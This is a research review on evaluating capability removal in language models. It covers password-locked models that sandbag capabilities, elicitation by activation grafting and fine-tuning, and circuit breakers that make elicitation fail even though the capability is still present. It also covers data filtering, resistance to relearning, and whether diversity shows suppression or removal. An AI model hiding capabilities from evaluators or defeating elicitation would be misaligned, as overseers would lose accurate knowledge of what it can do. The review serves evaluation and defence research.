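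Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, used locked models to evaluate a way of changing internal activity. They recorded activity with and without the password for about 40 questions, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction v of length one. They also recorded the usual position along that direction with the password present, t\*. When the password was absent, they replaced the activity h with

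h − (h·v)v + t\*v.

This replaces the current position along v with the unlocked one. They did this at five layers, selected by how closely the resulting outputs matched the unlocked model's. The table shows the share of the accuracy gap that each method recovered on new science questions, for four of the 11 models.

| Locked model | Grafting | Fine-tuning | Position set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
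| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98% | 102% | 34% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96% | 92% | 68% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 100% | 101% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 94% | 100% | 6% |

Across all 11 models, grafting recovered between 94 and 101 per cent, while a random direction recovered almost nothing. Values above 100 per cent mean the model did slightly better with grafting than with the password.

The last column shows that a plausible test can miss an ability that is fully present. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the position was about −28 when locked and 68 when unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until the position reached roughly 31, then jumped. Setting the position to zero moved the activity in the right direction but usually not far enough. An evaluator who tried only this test would have concluded that the 32-billion-parameter model had little knowledge of science.

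Grafting depends on having examples of honest behaviour. These need not be about the dangerous subject, since a direction taken from science questions also unlocked hazardous biology. But a direction taken from models prompted to answer wrongly recovered almost none of the ability that training had locked. Le and colleagues recovered only about 28 per cent of hidden dangerous knowledge without using the password, and an evaluator who suspects a real model of sandbagging would not have one.

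They then made the lock harder to bypass by adding circuit breakers, which scrambled the model's activity when the password was missing. Grafting now recovered −11 per cent of the gap, meaning it made accuracy slightly worse, and fine-tuning recovered no more than 19 per cent. The model still had the ability, since its accuracy with the password was within four percentage points of its original ceiling. Removing the parameters that circuit breaking had added also restored the ordinary lock.

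Both tests failed on a model that had lost almost none of its ability. Grafting failed because the circuit breakers scrambled the activity again in later layers. Even an edit that almost exactly restored the unlocked position recovered nothing. An evaluator without the password would have got the same results from a model that lacked the ability, so a failed attempt at elicitation does not prove that the ability was removed.

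Evaluators can also overestimate how much ability remains. On a circuit-broken model that other researchers had released, grafting seemed to recover 89 per cent of the gap when the evaluators looked only at the probabilities of the answer letters. But the model's text was often incoherent, and recovery was 35 per cent on a measure that required coherent answers, since explaining an answer is much harder than picking the right letter.

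### Copying the outputs into a new model

In the Korean experiment, the model that started from random parameters learned to match the control's outputs without acquiring hidden knowledge of Korean. Lee and colleagues turned this into a method for cases where no control exists. They first apply ordinary unlearning, then use distillation, training a fresh model to match the treated model's output probabilities. The fresh model learns the treated model's visible behavior but has no old parameters in which suppressed knowledge could remain.

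Distillation slowed relearning after each of the three unlearning methods tested, in some cases almost to the control's pace. It worked less well when unlearning had left more of the unwanted ability in place. In one test, the model was meant to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. RMU left it with 6.8 per cent accuracy on the forbidden problems and 62 per cent on the permitted ones, while a method that raises entropy left it with 1.3 per cent and 80 per cent. After distillation, the copy of the RMU model relearned faster than the copy of the other.

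Training a fresh model is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one and repairing it. If θ stands for the treated model's parameters and N for random noise, the damaged parameters are

(1 − α)θ + αβN.

With α = 0 the model is unchanged, and with α = β = 1 it starts from scratch. They then train the damaged model on the treated model's outputs until it regains at least 95 per cent of its performance on permitted tasks or they run out of training data. With more damage, the model relearned the unwanted capability more slowly, but repair took more compute. At its strongest setting, the method produced a model as resistant to relearning as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 per cent of the compute that retraining needed. Developers had to label only 0.01 per cent of the pre-training data, instead of all of it.

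Those results come from small models with about 100 million parameters. On Gemma 2 2B, a lighter version of the method slowed the relearning of hazardous knowledge but lowered the score on a general knowledge test by 4.88 per cent. Lee and colleagues suspect they repaired the model too little, since the text they used for the repair amounted to 0.015 per cent of its original training data.

### Leaving the knowledge out from the start

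Developers can also filter dangerous material out before pre-training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, some with text related to biological threats and some without it. Their simplest filter dropped every document containing at least two blocklisted terms, about 8 per cent of the pre-training documents. A more selective version used a classifier to decide which of those documents to drop. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the compute used for training.

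To measure how much knowledge remained in the models, the researchers had to correct the WMDP biology test. Always choosing the longest option gets 46 per cent of its questions right, so a model without the knowledge could score well above the 25 per cent expected from random guessing. The researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also scored each possible answer separately, so that a model could not compare the options. On this second test, the filtered models scored about as well as chance, and they showed no loss of general ability.

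The filtered models also resisted retraining for much longer than models with other safeguards. After O'Brien and colleagues trained them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of biology papers, they were still substantially less knowledgeable than the unfiltered model. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Circuit breakers on an unfiltered model failed quickly even when it was retrained on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which taught the filtered models no hazardous biology. This suggests that the circuit breakers in the password experiment might also have failed under longer or different retraining.

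The 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so a determined attacker could train for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data would be harder to obtain than computing power, because the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. Filtering also can't help with a finished model unless the developer retrains it from scratch.

A model that lacks knowledge can still use it when someone supplies it. The filtered models answered questions about biological threats well when the prompt included a summary of the relevant paper. Adding circuit breakers prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the models were both retrained and given a summary in the prompt. A test that lets a model search the web may therefore find a dangerous ability even after the knowledge has been successfully removed from the model.

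Filtering seems to work less well for tendencies such as toxicity. In other studies, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate after safety training than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues tested one family of such models and found that it did not consistently resist harmful retraining better than unfiltered models. They suggest that filtering works better for scientific facts because these are precise and come from a small number of documents, while a model needs no precise knowledge to be toxic or comply with a harmful request.

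## What a loss of diversity shows about removal

A model's answers can become uniform after safety training whether the training suppressed a failure or removed it, so uniformity alone does not show that the failure was only suppressed. It would be good evidence of suppression if it were common after suppression and rare after removal. Safety training can also have results other than these two.

### Four possible end states

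The table shows the results to expect from the main kinds of test under each of four end states. "Knowledge" means whatever underlies the failure, and "control" means the never-trained control.

| End state | Diversity on affected prompts | Failures in samples | Retraining speed | Internal readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge absent | Same as the control's, which may be high or low | As common as in the control, so not always zero | Same as the control's | Same as the control's |
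| Knowledge present but avoided | Low if the model refuses or repeats one wrong answer, high if training made it unsure | Rare, sometimes rarer than in the control | Usually faster than the control's | Usually show more than the control's |
| Outputs disrupted into nonsense | Low for one repeated string, high for random text | Few or none, even by guessing | Fast if only the output is broken, slow if the damage is deeper | Unreliable, because damage can also defeat a probe |
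| Failure confined to untested prompts | Often normal on tested prompts | None on tested prompts, possibly many on others | Possibly fast, but only the right prompts would show it | Possibly normal until a prompt sets off the failure |

Diversity separates these states poorly because it can be high or low in any of them. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) found that when unlearning is too strong, a model can ignore the whole prompt and produce meaningless text, such as a row of dots. A row of dots is as uniform as a stock refusal, but other nonsense, such as random characters, would get a high diversity score.

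The last state is easy to miss because evaluators often test the same items that the training targeted. *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) points out that many tests look for memorised items, although the influence of training data extends beyond them. The states can also overlap, since a model may avoid a subject on most prompts and still fail on a few that nobody tested.

### When uniform answers are what the developer wanted

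Safety training is meant to make outputs uniform in some ways. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* gives the example of toxicity, where a developer wants every output to score zero. If the training worked, every output would be non-toxic whether the model had lost the ability to write abuse or had only stopped using it.

Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, argues that whether variation is good or bad depends on the task's objective. It is usually a fault where the aim is factual accuracy or safety, and a benefit where the aim is creativity or fair representation of different groups. One prompt can involve several aims. Answers to a question about managing severe chronic pain, for example, should agree about dangerous doses and drug interactions but cover a range of treatments. A single diversity score for this prompt would combine disagreement about doses and interactions,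 which could injure someone, with variety in treatments, which could help.

*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) gives a finer classification, dividing tasks into eight categories and specifying which differences matter in each. No variation in content is useful for "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" because it has one right answer, while "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has many. For a mathematics problem, the method may vary but the result should not, and for a riddle, the creative elements should vary.

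As a check, 11 people marked 105 pairs of responses as meaningfully different or not, without seeing the categories. AI judges that applied the criterion for each category had correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 with the majority view, compared with 0.78 for embedding distance and 0.63 for a measure of vocabulary. The study was small, but it suggests that an evaluator should decide which differences matter before choosing a diversity score. None of the eight categories covers requests that a model should refuse, so a safety evaluator would need to add one.

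Outputs can also become more uniform because a model gives fewer wrong answers. This accounted for most of the lost variety on one set of programming exercises, but very little of it on a test of formatting rules. It can happen without any change in what a model is able to do. On the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K, training mainly made the right answer more reliable. Karouzos and colleagues found that their base model solved 56 per cent of the problems on the first attempt and the finished Think model solved 93 per cent, but every model they tested, including the base model, solved 94 to 97 per cent at least once in 16 attempts.

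The opposite happened on TruthfulQA, the benchmark of common misconceptions. For every model, taking the most common of 16 answers was less accurate than taking a single greedy answer, because the 16 answers tended to agree on the misconception. A fall in diversity does not show which of the two has happened.

### Suppression that leaves answers varied

A developer can suppress an answer without making the others more alike. Suppose a model gives a forbidden one-token answer with probability 0.4 and six harmless ones with probability 0.1 each. The effective number of answers is 5.7. The developer then subtracts 10 from the forbidden token's score just before the software converts scores to probabilities. This multiplies its odds against every other token by e⁻¹⁰. The forbidden answer's probability falls to about one in 33,000, each harmless answer's rises to almost exactly one in six, and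 the effective number of answers increases to 6.0.

Nothing inside the model has changed, so this is pure suppression, but diversity has gone up slightly. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, used the same method to check their tests. They applied it to 45 small models that had learned invented facts, and 12 passed every test based on outputs. Yang and Yeung note that retraining would have revealed the suppression, because a model suppressed this way relearns the facts at once.

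Unlearning methods that raise entropy can also leave a model's answers varied without removing what they target. Methods that only steer an image generator away from a concept can apparently do the same.

Karouzos and colleagues point out that a model could stay varied overall while losing particular viewpoints, or look collapsed while keeping the ones that matter most. Their diversity scores measure how far answers spread, so they can't show which views are missing.

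### Comparing diversity with the right model

Researchers usually compare a treated model with its starting model. This can mislead when the treatment is meant to remove knowledge, because a model without that knowledge may give more varied answers than the starting model. Suppose the treatment should remove an author's genre. The starting model gives the right genre 95 per cent of the time and divides the rest evenly among nine others, so its effective number of answers is 1.4. A control model never trained on text about the author picks evenly among ten genres, so its effective number of answers is 10.

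If training removed the knowledge, the answers should therefore become much more varied, going from 1.4 to 10. If it taught the model a stock refusal, the number would fall to 1. The successful removal would match the control and the refusal would be far from it, even though the refusal is much closer to the starting model.

The control has another advantage if it goes through the same post-training as the treated model, without the data to be forgotten. Any narrowing from ordinary preference training then affects both models and largely cancels out when they are compared, so the remaining difference is a better measure of what the unlearning did.

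Without a control, readers can easily mistake an extreme score for a good one. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* reports a test of how familiar a model is with the text it was meant to forget, where lower scores count as better. The starting model scored −1.8, the unlearning method PARS scored −104.6, and four other unlearning methods scored between −3.1 and −6.3. The comparison has no control, so readers can't tell how much of PARS's drop is forgetting and how much is overshooting.

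The choice of test also affects how close a model seems to the control. With LoUK, one method that Reisizadeh and colleagues tested, the model leaked in 4.9 per cent of single answers on TOFU, compared with 16.9 per cent for the control. Within 128 attempts, the figures were 60.2 and 62.2 per cent. An evaluator who looked only at 128 attempts would have missed the large difference in single answers.

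A match on familiar questions can also be misleading. Yang and Yeung made 820 treated models and compared them with controls that had learned the same material except for the facts to be forgotten. Some treated models came close to the control on the wordings used in training. But on new paraphrases, the average loss on the forgotten facts was 2.82 nats lower than for facts the model had never learned, which corresponds to about 17 times the probability. The methods had suppressed particular wordings and left much of the knowledge accessible through others.

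Even a match on new wordings would not prove removal. The bilingual model copied an English-only model's outputs but then quickly relearned Korean. *Erased, but Not Gone* therefore recommends also comparing the model's internal activity with the retrained model's and checking whether any remaining difference is random or structured. A structured difference is more worrying because it may be a trace of the forgotten data.

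The control also varies between training runs. When Yang and Yeung retrained their controls, a tenth of the facts typically shifted by more than 0.93 nats, or by more than 2.92 nats in the noisiest model family. Smaller gaps between a treated model and one control mean little. In experiments on image classification, *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) also found that results from a single starting model could be unrepresentative.

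Where a full control would take too much compute, Yoon and colleagues suggest substitutes such as repeating only the stage of training that introduced the data, running a smaller retraining study, or using the last version of the model before the data was added. Another option is to compare the forgotten facts with similar facts that the model never saw. This worked for Yang and Yeung's invented facts but failed on TOFU, where the style of a question helps a model guess the answer. The real control's loss was only about 0.5 to 2 nats on the forgotten answers, compared with about 8 on the unseen comparison questions, so the rule rejected every treated model and would have rejected even a perfect one.

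### Weighing the evidence

How much a collapse in diversity should change an evaluator's mind depends on how often it happens under each explanation. In odds form, Bayes' rule is

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | suppressed) / P(evidence | removed).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an evaluator considers suppression and removal equally likely, and that diversity collapses in 90 per cent of suppressed cases and 60 per cent of removed ones. A collapse is then 1.5 times as likely under suppression, so observing one raises the probability of suppression from 50 to 60 per cent. The absence of a collapse would be stronger evidence. It is four times as likely under removal, so it would lower the probability of suppression to 20 per cent.

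Next, the evaluator retrains the collapsed model, and it quickly recovers the forgotten material. Suppose such a fast recovery is ten times as likely if the material was suppressed as if it was removed. If the two results are independent within each group, the odds of suppression become 15 to 1, a probability of 94 per cent. Almost all of the increase comes from the retraining result.

If the results are not independent, the evaluator can't simply multiply the ratios. The second ratio has to be calculated among models that have already collapsed. Suppose 80 per cent of suppressed models recover quickly, whether or not they collapsed, while only 8 per cent of removed ones do, and all of those had collapsed. This might happen if harsh training had damaged their ordinary sentences and retraining repaired them, which would also restore a score based on shared wording. Among removed models that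 collapsed, the rate of quick recovery is then 8/60, or 13 per cent. The ratio is 6 instead of 10, and the probability of suppression is 90 per cent.

That correction is small because the collapse was weak evidence. Counting strong evidence twice causes a larger error. If a probe result were also ten times as likely under suppression as under removal, and independent of the other evidence, the odds of suppression would rise to 150 to 1, a probability of 99.3 per cent. If the probe and the retraining always agreed because they detected the same thing, the probe would add nothing and the probability would stay at 94 per cent.

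Evaluators can estimate real ratios by running a test on models whose condition they know. Yang and Yeung did this with a test that rejects a model if the facts to be forgotten are more familiar to the model than unseen ones. It rejected all 45 models that openly held the facts and accepted 44 of the 45 controls. But it also accepted 28 of the 45 models in which they had suppressed the forbidden answers by lowering the token scores, so a test that is very good at detecting untreated knowledge can still be poor at detecting suppression. If a model is equally likely to be a control or one of these suppressed models, a pass raises the probability of removal only to 44/72, or 61 per cent.

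The example also leaves out two of the four end states. If a failure occurs only on prompts outside the test, a clean result may be as likely as it would be after removal. The ratio would then be 1, and the result would not change the odds.

### What an evaluation report should state

The report should list the prompts or describe how the evaluators chose them, and say which ones the training had used. A diversity score is hard to interpret without its prompt, because small changes in wording can change the score a great deal. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* describes an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote short love stories about a nurse. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average difference between a story and the model's typical story was 0.32 with no fixed opening. When the story had to start with "At the altar, the nurse and her partner", the average fell to 0.04, and changing "her"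 to "his" raised it to 0.62.

Readers also need the temperature, the top-p value, the length limit and the rule for deciding whether two answers are the same. The evaluators should say whether users will get the same settings. They should also say whether the software filters answers or switches to greedy decoding when the model is confident.

Sample counts should cover prompts, answers per prompt, trained models and repeated controls, because each limits a different conclusion. Too few of any one can make a test useless. Yang and Yeung's first design compared four forgotten facts with four unseen ones. Eight facts can be divided into two groups of four in only 70 ways, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/70, or 0.014. Because the test checked 20 treated models at once, the threshold for rejection was 0.0025. It therefore could not have rejected any model, however much the model had retained,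 and it rejected none of the 820. With 16 unseen facts there are 4,845 divisions, and the test rejected 498.

Yoon and colleagues ask researchers to say where the control came from, what it approximates and what it does not. They also recommend measuring usefulness against the control, because keeping a skill that came only from the forgotten data is not a success.

The report should list every recovery method the evaluators tried, including those that found nothing, and give the retraining data, number of steps and type of probe used. It should also give the results of the same methods on the control. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) warns that retraining on material a model was meant to keep can teach it the facts targeted for removal, even if it never saw them before. The evaluators should also show that each method can recover the knowledge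 from a model known to hold it.

Each result should then come with the claim it can support.

| Result | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Diversity fell compared with the starting model | Training narrowed the outputs |
| No failures in n samples | The failure rate on these prompts, at these settings, is probably below the calculated upper bound |
| Failures and diversity match the control on new wordings | The model behaves like one that never saw the data on questions of this kind |
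| Recovery is no faster than the control's | This retraining found no sign of leftover knowledge |
| A probe reads no more than it does from the control | This probe found no sign of the knowledge at the layers tested |

The last three together make a reasonable case for removal, provided the tests don't share a weakness and the evaluators tried a wide range of prompts. When the evidence isn't strong enough, evaluators should be able to report that they reached no verdict. Yang and Yeung's revised procedure required a treated model to be about as close to the control as repeated controls were to one another. At least one treated model passed in 15 of 45 experiments, and the procedure returned "uncertified" in the other 30.
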